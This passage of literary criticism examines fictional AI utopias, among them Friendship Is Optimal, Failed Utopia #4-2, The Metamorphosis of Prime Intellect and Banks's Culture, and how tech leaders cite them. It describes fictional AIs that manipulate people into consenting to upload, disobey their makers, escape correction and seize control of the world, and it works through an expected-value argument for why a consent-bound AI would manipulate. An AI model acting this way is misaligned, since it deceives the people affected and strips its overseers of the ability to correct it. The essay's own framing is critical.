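Complexity of value is Yudkowsky's claim that no simple quantity, such as pleasure, captures everything humans care about. He had argued for it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines a time machine called the Outcome Pump. The user states a condition, and the machine keeps resetting time until the condition comes true. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The user also wanted her alive and unhurt, which a human rescuer would have known without being told. Yudkowsky then adds a button for users who regret the result and has the machine avoid any future in which it is pressed, but a burning beam kills the user before he can reach it.

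In *Three Worlds Collide*, the ship's pilot sends humanity a last message: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The Lady 3rd's list of things to remove is short, and few people would say they enjoy anything on it. Yudkowsky wants readers to feel that removing these things would be a greater loss than it seems.

The All The Tropes wiki page *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that the plot undermines this message. People usually object to wireheading because it would leave them with nothing but pleasure, but the Superhappies also have friends, create new things and explore the universe. Like everyone else, they came to the exploded star because they had noticed something odd and wanted to investigate, and they were delighted to meet new species.

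The objection is largely right. One reader of *The Super Happy People* said "sign me up", reasoning that the aliens grow and learn, so if they still prefer happiness to painful growth, he probably would too. Even Akon, who dreads the change, expects people to keep art, stories and love. Yudkowsky told readers he had made the Superhappies as nice as aliens could be while still opposed to human values, and noticed that some readers agreed with them. Their niceness helps the symmetry argument, because the humans can't dismiss them as monsters. But it weakens the case for complexity, because the Superhappies seem to have lost very little by removing pain.

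The way the Superhappies bargain supports Yudkowsky better. They are willing to change their tastes, their art and what they do with their young, as long as their total pleasure does not fall significantly. They don't ask for similar protection for their friendships or curiosity. A species they meet later might therefore persuade them to trade those for something equally pleasant, though the story never shows them losing either.

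"Three Worlds Collide" never shows a human being who has been changed. The Normal Ending stops as Akon enters the alien ship, and says that he lived happily ever after. The ending's horror comes from people's fear of the change and from what they do to escape it. To support his claim, Yudkowsky would have needed to follow Akon for another week and show that his life lacked something readers would also miss.

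### The humanity that the crew save

The humans in the story are quite different from its readers. The Confessor is about five hundred years old and one of the few people alive who grew up on the old Earth. In the fourth part, *Interlude with the Confessor* (2009), he tells Akon that his generation nearly overthrew the government when their descendants legalised rape. Akon cannot imagine what harm they expected, and asks how much money they lost by betting on a disaster.

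The passage dominated the comments. Some readers guessed that the word had come to mean something like a tickle fight, or that everyone could easily defend themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined a society that had changed the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them. An unwanted kiss there might be a violation, as posting a naked photograph is now, but would not carry a threat of injury or death. He admitted that none of this was in the story.

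One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had used a loaded word, "rape", for a practice he hadn't explained. She said that rape was a means of torturing and dominating women, and that science fiction already had too many male ideas about how women's sexuality should work in a perfect world. Another pointed out that the example would make many women too uncomfortable to treat it as a hypothetical, a difficulty most male readers would not have. Others defended the passage as a reminder that people in the past would also have found much of modern life immoral.

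A change in sexual ethics is a reasonable way to make that point, but the critics are right that the story lacks an explanation. Readers can't tell whether the new law is harmless or whether Akon's society has stopped noticing its victims. In the last part, while the crew wait to die, the Confessor reveals that he raped and murdered a girl when he was seventeen. He therefore knows what Akon cannot imagine, but readers still don't learn whether anyone suffers under the new law.

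The changed law also limits what the Confessor can be saving in the True Ending. He can't be saving human values as they were in his youth, because people have already altered their bodies and morals so much that he once thought the future had gone wrong. At most, he is saving his descendants' freedom to change without aliens deciding how. Yet he asks neither them nor the fifteen billion people of Huygens. Akon hadn't asked anyone either, whereas the Culture at least voted before it fought the Idirans.

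### An AI that imposes happiness

Evolution gave the Superhappies their values, so there was no design mistake to correct. Yudkowsky had written about such a mistake a few weeks earlier in "Failed Utopia #4-2" (January 2009), a short story for his series on fun theory. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell to find that he is young again and his missing fingertip has grown back. He shares the cell with a strikingly beautiful woman, who says she is five minutes old, and a withered figure that turns out to be an AI.

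The AI describes its maker as a fool who was almost wise. He wanted people to be happy, and believed that this wish contained all the others. He also gave the AI 107 precautions, such as not wanting to lie or to tamper with people's minds. The AI then grew enormously more powerful in about three hours. It concluded that men and women could make each other fairly happy, but not as happy as partners designed for the purpose. It has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal companions for both. It expects everyone to be considerably happier in about a week, although Stephen will not see his wife or daughter for decades.

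When Stephen protests, the AI says it fully understands. It can predict all his arguments and knows how people would have wanted their AI to behave, but nobody programmed it to care. Its maker's main error was to specify people's future happiness as the goal, when he wanted them to have good lives. That would have included keeping their promises, staying with their families and having a say in what happened to them. His precautions could block only the dangers he had thought of, and none of them made the AI stop when people objected. He had deliberately left out such a rule because he knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

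As a precaution, the AI is forbidden to alter minds, and this helps to cause the disaster. Without this rule, the AI might have made Stephen and his wife perfectly content with each other. Instead, it changes everything around them.

Another precaution does work, a rule that the AI must shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. When Stephen adds his request, 89.8% already have. The AI soon vanishes, without a trick like the one that kills the Outcome Pump's user. But the rule doesn't require it to undo what it has done, so Stephen is still on Mars.

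Some readers thought the new world sounded rather good. In a later LessWrong discussion, *SEQ RERUN Failed Utopia 42*, one critic complained that the story treats women only as romantic partners. Neither Stephen nor the AI mentions the colleagues and friends of the other sex whom people would also miss. A defender replied that the world is meant to be a failure, one of countless ways an almost correct AI could go wrong. That answers the suspicion that Yudkowsky approves of the arrangement, but the complaint also affects what kind of mistake the story shows. If people would miss those friends badly enough, they would be less happy on Mars, and the AI would have miscalculated. The story shows an error in the AI's goal only if the AI is right that nearly everyone will be happier.

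## Friendship Is Optimal and the machine that satisfies values

CelestAI, the superintelligence in Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal*, must get a person's consent before moving them anywhere, whereas nobody asks Stephen Grass whether he would like to live on Mars. Iceman's story shows how little protection such a rule can give. In an earlier story, a programmer thinks of similar rules when it is almost too late. Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, is about a computer that must protect people from harm and then gains control over matter.

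### The rescue of Caroline Hubert

The computer's maker, Lawrence, builds Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into all his machines. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Lawrence keeps the source code secret so that nobody can remove the laws and use his machines to guide missiles.

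The machine protects people even when they tell it not to, because the First Law outranks the Second. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear in public with Lawrence again, and when he threatens to order it to, it replies that it cannot obey. He could probably delete its association between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of its first independent decision to do so.

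Soon afterwards, the company that paid for Prime Intellect threatens to shut it down. To prove its worth, the machine studies a strange physical effect that its chips use to communicate, and within a minute it learns to move objects at a distance. It sends a government adviser back to another building without asking him. Lawrence hurriedly tries to add three rules. Prime Intellect accepts that altering a person without permission and reading someone's mind to predict their behaviour both count as harm. It rejects a rule against using technology to manipulate people's surroundings without permission, because this would conflict with something the First Law already requires.

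Prime Intellect's rise to godlike power begins as an attempt to save one patient, Caroline Hubert, who is 106, riddled with cancer and dying of a morphine overdose in a nearby hospital. It squeezes her heart until it can make the heart beat electrically, takes the morphine out of her body molecule by molecule, and then removes her tumours. Her pain returns once the morphine is gone, but the machine doesn't know that. It needs more computing power to keep her alive, so it copies its circuits into a block of silicon nearly ten times as powerful as the original, and many more blocks follow.

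The rule it rejected would have mattered most, because a machine barred from touching people but free to rearrange everything around them can still decide how they live. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" does this when it leaves Stephen's mind alone but takes away his family. But Lawrence's wording was unworkable, because almost any use of technology changes somebody's surroundings, and a patient whose heart has stopped can't give permission.

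Lawrence could still try to cut the power, but he can't bring himself to do it. He realises that he built the machine to prove he could, not to make the world better.

According to the Goodreads page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the machine makes every human immortal and instantly provides whatever anyone says they want. Caroline finds no meaning in this life and forgets her emptiness only in violent and obscene displays. In the novel's cover text, Williams explains that Lawrence had not realised how much harm such an intelligent machine could perceive. The First Law sets no limit on what counts as harm, so a machine that has abolished death can start on danger and discomfort. Yet it either doesn't count Caroline's sense of pointlessness as harm or can't cure it while it keeps removing every difficulty from her life.

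### A superintelligence for a toy company

Iceman alludes to Williams's novel when the programmer Hanna daydreams that her AI will discover some basic law of physics and become omnipotent at once, then scolds herself for magical thinking. The TV Tropes page *Friendship is Optimal* lists this among the story's references. CelestAI has some implausible nanotechnology, but most of its power comes from thinking very fast and understanding people very well.

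Hanna runs a games studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts. She made an earlier AI, Loki, for a game about Norse gods, and it showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio switched it off. She fears somebody else will build a worse one and fail to switch it off. When the toy company Hasbro commissions an online *My Little Pony* game, she creates an AI to run it, makes it look like the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and gives it the single goal of satisfying everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

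Events in the story justify Hanna's fear. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI, which CelestAI destroys just before it can release a plague that would force every human face into something like a smile. CelestAI also deletes Hanna's research from every website it can find, and persuades as many as it can of the programmers who could repeat her work to move into the game. This protects humanity from worse machines, but leaves nobody able to build one that could stop CelestAI. According to TV Tropes, there are hints that Hanna roughly knew what would happen and thought it the best outcome available. Even so, she was rich enough to develop any AI she liked, and did not have to tie one to a range of toys.

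Most of Hanna's goal is well chosen. She asks for people's values to be satisfied, and people value much besides the happiness that the maker of the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" asked for. David, a lonely young man who becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks, can move his new body perfectly right away but has to learn magic from scratch, because he enjoys working things out. People who like fighting can fight. CelestAI even lets some people die, if they ask to and it concludes that death would satisfy their values. Caroline's complaint should be rare in Equestria, the world of the game, since anyone who needs difficulty gets it. Hardly anybody is bored after hundreds of millions of years, although that is partly because CelestAI will remove boredom from anyone who asks.

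CelestAI can find out what people care about by examining each uploaded mind, so Hanna doesn't have to list those things for it, and the complexity of human values is no obstacle.

The word "satisfy" causes more trouble. If a father wants his daughter to be safe, a false report that she is safe doesn't give him what he wants, even if it makes him content. CelestAI appears to aim for the contentment. TV Tropes describes it as trying to maximize each individual's satisfaction, which it can measure because it knows exactly how each brain works. It awards its ponies points called bits. David notices that a sudden insight has earned him four times as many bits as a particularly good round of sex, and wonders whether the insight will really make him four times as happy. If the points depend only on what happens in David's mind, events he never learns about can't reduce them.

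### Why everyone has to be a pony

Hasbro wanted to sell a game, so CelestAI is allowed to satisfy people only through friendship and ponies. Everyone who moves to Equestria permanently has to become a pony, and CelestAI also alters their minds so that they find ponies attractive and know how ponies behave in company. It departs from the cartoon where this lets it change people less. For example, ponies are vegetarian, but they can eat plants that taste of meat.

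Lars, who has made a fortune from the game and thinks ponies are girly, spends a miserable first month in Equestria as Hoppy Times. He then learns that CelestAI could have made him enjoy being a pony, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would choose the change himself. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it has just done so. He agrees to the change and afterwards spends most of his time drinking and having sex.

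The restriction to ponies benefits nobody who didn't already like them. A sensible designer might drop it after the first complaint, but nobody can correct CelestAI once it controls the world, so a marketing decision from about 2011 restricts people's lives for as long as the machine lasts. People who don't want ponies in their lives must either put up with them or agree to be changed into people who like them.

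One LessWrong reader thought the ponies helped the story, because they are strange enough to make Equestria obviously somebody else's wish fulfilment. They also make it easier to see Hanna's mistake, which was to choose how everyone else would live. If she had required everyone to live in tasteful cottages by the sea, many readers might not have noticed the mistake.

### How CelestAI gets people to agree

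Uploading destroys the human body, so people cannot go back. CelestAI may not upload people or alter their minds unless they agree in speech or writing, and it may not coerce them. But Hanna did not require the consent to be informed, and her definition of coercion is narrow. When Lars complains that arranging events to make people upload amounts to forcing them, CelestAI replies that this does not meet its program's definition of coercion.

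The AI later has him come to one of its centres, where he gets drunk on a single virtual beer. According to TV Tropes, the scene suggests that the AI put a large dose of alcohol directly into his blood. He then says the necessary words, which is all Hanna's rule requires, though few courts or medical ethics committees would accept this as consent.

David needs less pressure. CelestAI knows that he is unhappy about women and tells him that the attractive ones at college chase a minority of "bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life about girls wanting someone nice. The story doesn't present this theory as fact, but it sways David. He has also grown fond of Butterscotch, a pony in the game whom he defended from a bully, and CelestAI controls both Butterscotch and her troubles. CelestAI seldom lies outright, because people who caught it would stop trusting it, and it can usually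 persuade them just as well by leaving things out.

Readers may be glad about some of the departures. Many of the first people to go are terminally ill. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to one of the centres and becomes a young pegasus called Almond Tart. Children normally can't make such a large, irreversible decision, but sending her home would also be hard to defend. CelestAI ignores the difference between Rachel and Lars because both agreed to go.

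An invented example shows why a machine with this rule would tend to manipulate people. Suppose CelestAI gives someone's life a score of 100 if they emigrate and 40 if they stay. An honest offer has a 30% chance of winning their consent, and a manipulative one has a 95% chance. The honest offer has an expected score of 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 40 = 58, and the manipulative offer has 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97. CelestAI would choose manipulation, even without malice, because it has the higher expected score.

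Hanna could have told CelestAI to subtract points for each manipulation. The two offers differ by 39 points, so manipulation would still score higher with any smaller penalty. A fixed penalty would also fail if the stakes rose. If emigrating scored 1,000, because people live so long in Equestria, the difference would be 624 points, and CelestAI would manipulate despite a 39-point penalty.

A safer rule would count a manipulated "yes" as a "no". The person would then stay, and the manipulative offer would score only the 40 points for staying. The table compares the two rules and adds a case in which life outside Equestria has become so bad that staying scores only 10 and an honest offer succeeds 80% of the time.

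| Offer | Chance of a "yes" | Expected score if any "yes" counts | Expected score if only an honest "yes" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 58 | 58 |
| Manipulative | 95% | 97 | 40 |
| Honest, after life outside has got worse | 80% | 82 | 82 |

The new rule makes honesty better than manipulation, but it also gives CelestAI a reason to let the world decay. It could then describe the misery outside with complete accuracy, and people would choose to leave. Something similar happens in the story. People abandon essential but unsatisfying jobs, and those who stay watch civilisation slowly collapse. Lars's money buys less and less as everyone who might sell him something emigrates.

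A rule about individual consent can't prevent this, because each person who leaves, even after an honest conversation, makes life a little harder for those who stay. Lawrence was trying to deal with this kind of problem when he told Prime Intellect not to manipulate people's surroundings. A better version might require CelestAI to keep the hospitals, farms and power stations running for anyone who wants to stay. This would take few of its resources, and staying would still score at least 40.

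Although most people value not being deceived, CelestAI's goal would rule out manipulation only if the deception made Equestria much less satisfying for them. In the example, honesty would be the better choice only if emigrating after a manipulative offer were worth less than about 59 points instead of 100. Few people would resent the deception enough to lose 41 points in a world that otherwise suited them perfectly, and anyone who did could ask CelestAI to remove the feeling. People who never discovered the trick would lose nothing by a measure that counts only their own satisfaction.

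### Someone who wants to go

Iceman let other writers set stories in his world. In *Caelum Est Conterrens*, whose Latin title means "Heaven is terrifying", Chatoyance follows Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to decide whether to move into it for good. CelestAI does not need to get her drunk or threaten her to interest her. One early reader said the sequel filled a gap in the original by showing how ordinary players become so involved that they consider moving into the game. Another was delighted that CelestAI tells Síofra to go to bed.

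This makes the case for emigration more sympathetic than Lars's story does. CelestAI pays attention to Síofra and offers her something she already wants, and a person might reasonably accept. But Chatoyance also raises a problem that honest offers wouldn't solve. In her summary of the story, she asks whether Síofra can hope to understand what uploading means, and whether she can trust the machine that explains it. Doctors seeking a patient's consent must describe the treatment in terms the patient can follow. To consent to uploading, Síofra would have to judge whether the pony who wakes up in Equestria will be her or only a copy, a question philosophers have disputed for decades.

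She also has to rely on a teacher who knows exactly what will persuade her. Iceman wrote in the comments that critics were right to complain that his CelestAI talked to every character in the same way, "when of course she would" adapt to each of them. Such a machine could choose, from a thousand true answers to Síofra's question, the one most likely to make her say yes. The example gave an honest offer a fixed 30% chance of success, but an honest machine that can choose its words freely could raise that chance a lot. It would help to tell people how the machine chose its words and then ask them again. Anyone who then changed their mind had probably not given the kind of consent that should count.

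The early readers shared some of Síofra's mixed feelings. One was disturbed that the game pronounces Síofra's unusual name correctly without help, while another thought a good game should do this. Chatoyance told a reader who found the game's pause button odd that it would be useful to anyone who needed the toilet during a tense scene. The reader enjoyed the danger of leaving a character unattended, and guessed that CelestAI would leave the button out for players who felt the same way.

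### Who counts as human

CelestAI persuades nearly everyone on Earth to upload. The last man alive refuses until he dies, a few decades after most people have left. CelestAI obeys the consent rule and never uploads him against his will. Shortly after his death, it starts turning the planet into computers, which kills every remaining animal and plant. It does the same to the rest of the solar system, the Milky Way and one galaxy after another, because more computers can give the ponies more satisfaction.

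Hanna told CelestAI to satisfy the values of humans, and its definition of a human seems to depend on the structure of the brain. In a distant galaxy it finds a six-limbed species whose brains are similar enough to qualify, so it persuades them to upload. It finds other intelligent beings whose brains are too different, and uses them and their planets as raw material. Few people would call the six-limbed aliens human, and many would think the other beings had just as much right to live.

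The two ways of getting the definition wrong have very different consequences. A species that CelestAI includes by mistake is persuaded, as humanity is, and ends up in Equestria, while a species that it leaves out by mistake dies. This is a reason to prefer a broad definition. But if Hanna had included everything with a nervous system, CelestAI would have had to satisfy the values of mosquitoes, which far outnumber humans.

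Hanna could have avoided the choice by adding a separate rule against destroying inhabited planets, whether or not their inhabitants counted as human. Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass, so sparing it and planets like it would hardly have reduced the number of computers CelestAI could build. But CelestAI gives no weight to what lives on such a planet, so even a tiny gain justifies destroying it. Hanna never thought about this when she wrote the limits on its behaviour.

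Many people in Equestria would presumably be horrified to learn that CelestAI exterminates whole alien civilisations for their benefit. Hanna's definition of "human" determines which aliens die. CelestAI acts against these people's values, in the ordinary sense, every time it reaches another inhabited world. But they probably never find out, so they remain as satisfied as before, and CelestAI measures only their satisfaction.

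### Companions made to order

CelestAI builds Equestria as a set of private worlds, called shards, and fills each with ponies designed to suit the one or more former humans who live there. David's shard has about twenty mares to every stallion, and Lars's has closer to a hundred. Old friends can still meet, but not always easily. David's friend James runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only some of the time.

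The designed ponies are conscious, at least by the time anyone lives among them. When David arrives, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a mind of her own. She keeps most of her history from the game, but CelestAI changes some of it, including the constant bullying. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI values such ponies exactly as much as it values humans.

They therefore get a great deal of care, but nobody asks for their consent. CelestAI needs consent to change an existing mind but not to design a new one. It may not make David love someone unless he agrees, but it may create someone who already loves him, because she doesn't exist beforehand and so can't refuse. Butterscotch is happy, and CelestAI values her happiness for its own sake. But it made her because David would like her, and a human whose parents had chosen their character to suit a particular neighbour might feel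 wronged, even if the neighbour was pleasant.

In November 2025, John David Pressman, who writes about AI, suggested a reason why CelestAI creates companions when it could easily play every part itself. It is better company than any pony, and it already sleeps with many of the people in its care. But Pressman thinks people would resent watching it outdo them all day. Most of us tolerate geniuses because they aren't in our circle of friends. So CelestAI gives everyone new friends, with whom they can forget how far above them it is.

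He uses the story to explain a fear he thinks people seldom admit. Machines might one day satisfy every human desire better than another human could. Even if the machines were kind and generous, people would have to live with being inferior, and might have to do it alone, since their friends would rather spend time with the machines. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds, who also live among people they can outdo at everything. CelestAI solves the problem by arranging people's lives more carefully than the Culture does, but people in Equestria have no more say in what happens to the galaxy than people on Masaq' do, and they know much less about it.

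Pressman's reading fits the story, although Hanna's goal requires friendship and so would probably have produced companions anyway. He goes too far in describing everyone and everything in Equestria as CelestAI in disguise. He also says that the companions are full people with as much moral worth as the uploaded minds, and they can hardly be both. Before David emigrates, CelestAI plays Butterscotch herself. Afterwards Butterscotch is a separate person, even though CelestAI chose her character and could presumably have made her very different. David might still feel cheated if he learned how their friendship began, but he would be wrong to conclude that he had no friend.

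### Heaven, hell or a lucky escape

In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, the essayist Gwern reports that *Friendship Is Optimal* split its readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. This is an impression, since he gives no count. The reaction he calls typical combines both views, because these readers think Equestria would be hell but "better than our world today".

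Someone who is ill, poor or lonely could understandably hate the idea of living as a pony among made-to-order friends and still prefer it to the next thirty years of their current life. Whether Equestria is better than the present is also a separate question from whether Hanna should have built it, since she might have built an AI without the ponies, the loophole about consent or the narrow definition of "human".

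On the forum for the Eldraeverse, another science fiction setting, a post called *Friendship is Optimal* judges Hanna's work against what else might have happened. Most of humanity survives in some recognisable form and has its values satisfied, which the post calls absurdly lucky for people meddling with the creation of gods, like a moon landing launched from a back garden. The post adds that the Eldraeverse's own superintelligence would be happy to satisfy anyone through friendship and ponies if that really suited them, but with tighter rules on consent and some ethical limits.

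The comparison is fair to Hanna, because at least one rival AI was about to kill or disfigure everyone. But CelestAI also destroys other intelligent species, which makes humanity's luck look much less impressive. If it finds even a few in each galaxy, its victims soon outnumber the eight billion or so people it could have saved on Earth, and it does more harm than a machine that killed all of us and then stopped. Readers who call the story a utopia are usually thinking about life in a shard. Others may agree about that life but disagree about the story because they also consider the beings outside the shards.

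Iceman wrote *Friendship Is Optimal* partly to draw attention to AI safety research, and has since withdrawn it as a forecast. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* notes that some fans had to be told the story was cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. Pressman thinks such readers are typical. He considers the story nominally horror, but says its main effect is to make people long for pony heaven. He says the same of Prime Intellect, though Williams gave his heroine good reason to hate her paradise.

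Pressman offers no survey, and if Gwern is right about an even split, about half the readers do feel the horror. But many of them may still be tempted, as the typical reaction suggests. Iceman's storytelling encourages this. Readers get to know David, see him lonely, and then see him happy with Butterscotch. The civilisations that CelestAI takes apart appear near the end and include no character readers could miss.

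## Who cites these works and what they take from them

When the heads of technology companies name fiction that shows a good future with AI, they usually choose Banks's Culture novels and seldom mention Yudkowsky's or Iceman's stories. Most refer to Banks only briefly, in an interview or a social media post, and they take quite different things from him, but Dario Amodei has used one of the novels in an argument. Writers on AI risk draw on both the Culture novels and rationalist fiction, often to disagree with them.

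### Elon Musk

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, lands its boosters on uncrewed floating platforms called drone ships. According to VICE's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi?*, two of these are named after Banks's intelligent spacecraft *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. Both names come from *The Player of Games*. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, mistakenly call the vessels rockets and misattribute the names to *Excession*. They also report that Musk's family office, the firm that manages his fortune, is named Excession.

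Musk was reading *Excession* in the summer of 2015, when a VICE article suggested that he was afraid of humanity turning into the Culture. A few months earlier he had said that a superintelligence might capture people and inject them with dopamine and serotonin to make them happy, and that with luck we would be like a pet labrador. The injections don't match the Culture, whose citizens control their own drug glands and aren't captured. But critics of the Culture also compare its humans to pets, so Musk feared something close to the relationship between humans and machines in books he was enjoying.

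In a June 2018 post, Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain ...", without mentioning the machines that make Banks's anarchy possible. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) quotes the post.

At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, Elon Musk named the Culture books as the best picture of a future with AI, but did not mention their anarchism. He said that in a benign future probably none of us would have a job, and he expected a "universal high income" to replace wages. He wondered whether life would still have meaning if machines did everything better, and suggested that people might give meaning to the AI. Banks's novels show nearly the reverse, with Minds that have their own purposes and pastimes and humans who worry about being useless.

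A universal income also differs from the Culture's arrangement, because somebody has to pay it and could stop. Musk came closer to Banks at a US–Saudi investment forum in Washington in November 2025, where he recommended the books again, pointed out that there is no money in them, and guessed that money would eventually stop mattering if AI and robots kept improving. This follows Banks's reasoning that money is a form of rationing, but leaves out the other half of his explanation, that nobody in the Culture owns the machines that produce everything.

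### Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has praised the Culture novels consistently. Boucher and McAvan collect remarks from 2018, 2020 and 2023 in which he calls the series "brilliant" and "formative" and singles out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*. He also describes the Culture as the best picture of a future after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In 2020, he said the books represent how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it.

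Other species built the Culture's AIs in the novels, so Hassabis adds a step that Banks deliberately left out. His remark is a reasonable description of where we might end up, but the books are no help in getting there.

In July 2026 Hassabis published a post calling for a framework to steer AI development, with AGI possibly only a few years away. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Hassabis says that solving the technical problems would still leave economic and philosophical ones. He asks what economic models would let everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world", what values we want to live by, and what would give life purpose. The passage does not mention Banks, and "post-scarcity" is too common a term to show that Hassabis had him in mind. Banks had answers to all three questions, but Hassabis leaves them open, so he is not offering the Culture as the solution.

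Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, chose *The Player of Games* in 2015 for "A Year of Books", a public reading project. He introduced it as a change from the social science he had been reading, and drew no lesson from it about how to develop AI.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when discussing a planned television version of *Consider Phlebas*. Amazon announced the series in 2018 but had dropped it by 2020, when its writer said that Banks's estate had not wanted to go ahead. In 2025 the trade press reported that Amazon was trying again with a new writer. Bezos was promoting something his company hoped to sell, though he may well have wanted to make it because he loved the book. The novel is also an odd place to look for his idea of utopia, because its main character is fighting to destroy the Culture.

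Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often appears on the same list. Boucher and McAvan's abstract includes him among the billionaires who have declared a preference for Banks. But the article itself cites only commentators who think OpenAI's vision of the future resembles the Culture, and it quotes nothing from Altman about the books. That resemblance doesn't show that he has read them, so without a statement of his own he should come off the list.

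### Amodei and the game of Azad

The most substantial use of Banks by the head of an AI company is in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. The essay sets out what he hopes powerful AI could achieve. Near the end, he observes that his vision seems both radical and obvious, as if many attempts to imagine a good world would arrive at roughly the same place, and he uses *The Player of Games* to explain why.

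He describes the Culture as a society with principles similar to his own. He says the game that decides who rules the empire of Azad is so complex that players' strategies tend to reflect their political and philosophical outlook. He concludes from Gurgeh's victory over the emperor that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition and the survival of the fittest.

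Amodei then suggests that the Culture's values win because they are the sum of a million small decisions, each with a clear moral force that draws people to the same side. For example, it is easy to argue that children should not die of diseases we can prevent, then that everyone's children have the same right, and then that we should work together to protect them. Most people also agree that those who hurt others needlessly should be punished, and it is a short step to saying that punishments should be consistent. Amodei thinks that intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy build on each other in a way that destructive impulses often don't, and that, followed to their conclusion, they lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. He calls this at least a statistical tendency in history, which AI could speed up.

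The novel supports him on one important point, which is that Gurgeh wins by playing as the Culture would. He spreads his pieces across the board in a loose network without an obvious hierarchy, and fights hard only when attacked. Banks clearly meant readers to see a contest between two ways of life, which the gentler one wins.

Banks also gives a reason why a cruel society might play badly. Gualeni (2021), in *Fictional Games and Utopia*, points out that the empire's ruling class keeps the best education and coaching for itself and uses genetic manipulation, sterilisation and deportation to suppress everyone else's intelligence. The empire therefore draws its players from a small part of its population, while the Culture can choose from trillions of healthy, educated people. Real societies that refuse to educate women or minorities waste ability in the same way. This may be a better argument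 for Amodei's conclusion than the one he gives.

The match is far from a fair test of values. The Culture is thousands of years ahead of the empire. It picks one of its best players ever and has a machine train him throughout a two-year voyage. If the empire had had the Minds and the Culture had had only ordinary coaches, the result might well have been different, even with each side's values unchanged.

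Gualeni notes that the Azadians also form temporary alliances in the game, usually between factions with common interests. In a cruel society, the people who benefit from the cruelty can be very good at cooperating with each other, and successful empires have usually needed them to be.

Gurgeh beats the emperor, Nicosar, but doesn't persuade him of anything. Nicosar accuses him of treating a battle like a dance and turns to violence, which fails only because the Culture's drone has better technology. The win doesn't persuade the public either, since the empire's news services have already announced that Gurgeh is out of the tournament. The empire falls, but not through the process Amodei describes, in which millions of people follow their intuitions about fairness to a new conclusion.

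The Idiran war would have suited Amodei's argument better, because the peaceful society won even though the two sides had broadly comparable technology and the Idirans were far more committed to fighting. But Banks decided who would win both contests. Amodei's next piece of support has the same weakness. He cites what he calls a well-known post by the blogger Scott Alexander for the idea that competition defeats itself and tends to produce compassion. Albert Wenger points out in *Machina Deus* that the post is a story. *The Goddess of Everything Else* is a fable in which a goddess gradually persuades creatures bred to kill and multiply to do other things as well.

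There are also reasons to doubt the general claim. Suppose two societies start out the same size. One puts everything into growth and grows 3% a year, while the other spends part of its wealth on comfort and art and grows 2%. After 500 years the first is about 130 times larger. Kindness may bring advantages that outweigh this, such as trust, willing allies and less need for guards, but whether it does is a question for history and economics. Intuitions other than those Amodei lists also build on each other. Loyalty to one's own group and the desire for revenge are just as natural, and feuds and arms races show that they can accumulate over generations.

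Amodei takes the Culture's morality but leaves out its government by machines. The Culture has no laws, so it can hardly have the rule of law, and The New Atlantis describes all power there as lying with the Minds. Wenger complains that a reader new to the series could think Amodei's paragraphs were simply about values, when the novels describe a civilisation under benevolent machine gods. The people in it, he says, have a vague sense of being played with. Amodei doesn't want to copy the Culture's economy either. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in notes on the essay, Amodei doubts that AI could plan an economy well, and says governments probably won't and perhaps shouldn't hand over economic policy even if it could.

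Gualeni draws almost the opposite lesson from the same contest. He thinks the game matters because its outcome is uncertain. If an outsider can beat the emperor, then power that looked permanent could always change, even in the worst dictatorship. Gurgeh says in the novel that the best games include an element of chance, and that the future can be shaped because nobody can fully predict it. This reading is hopeful, but it doesn't guarantee that decent people will win, since good political orders can fall too.

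Amodei's argument about moral intuitions does not depend on the novel. He uses the novel to make an idea vivid, much as he did in January 2026, when he opened an essay on the dangers of AI with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. Reading the match as an illustration is harmless, but taking it as evidence that good values win is the mistake Yudkowsky warned about in 2007.

### Writers on AI risk

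In December 2008 Yudkowsky said that Banks was "the one to beat" among writers of utopias. He meant this as praise, and he also intended to do better. He used the Culture to work out what he wanted to avoid, above all machines that take over the role of main character. He said which part of the Culture he would remove and what he would replace it with, which is closer engagement than any company head has shown in public.

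Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in a 2022 post that an amazing future would need superintelligence but that building it carelessly would probably destroy everything of value. He wanted readers to think about how good the future would be if a randomly chosen alien species controlled it. To help them imagine this, he recommended the stories *Three Worlds Collide* and "Kindness to Kin" because their aliens really do have different minds, while those in most science fiction are, he said, humans in funny suits.

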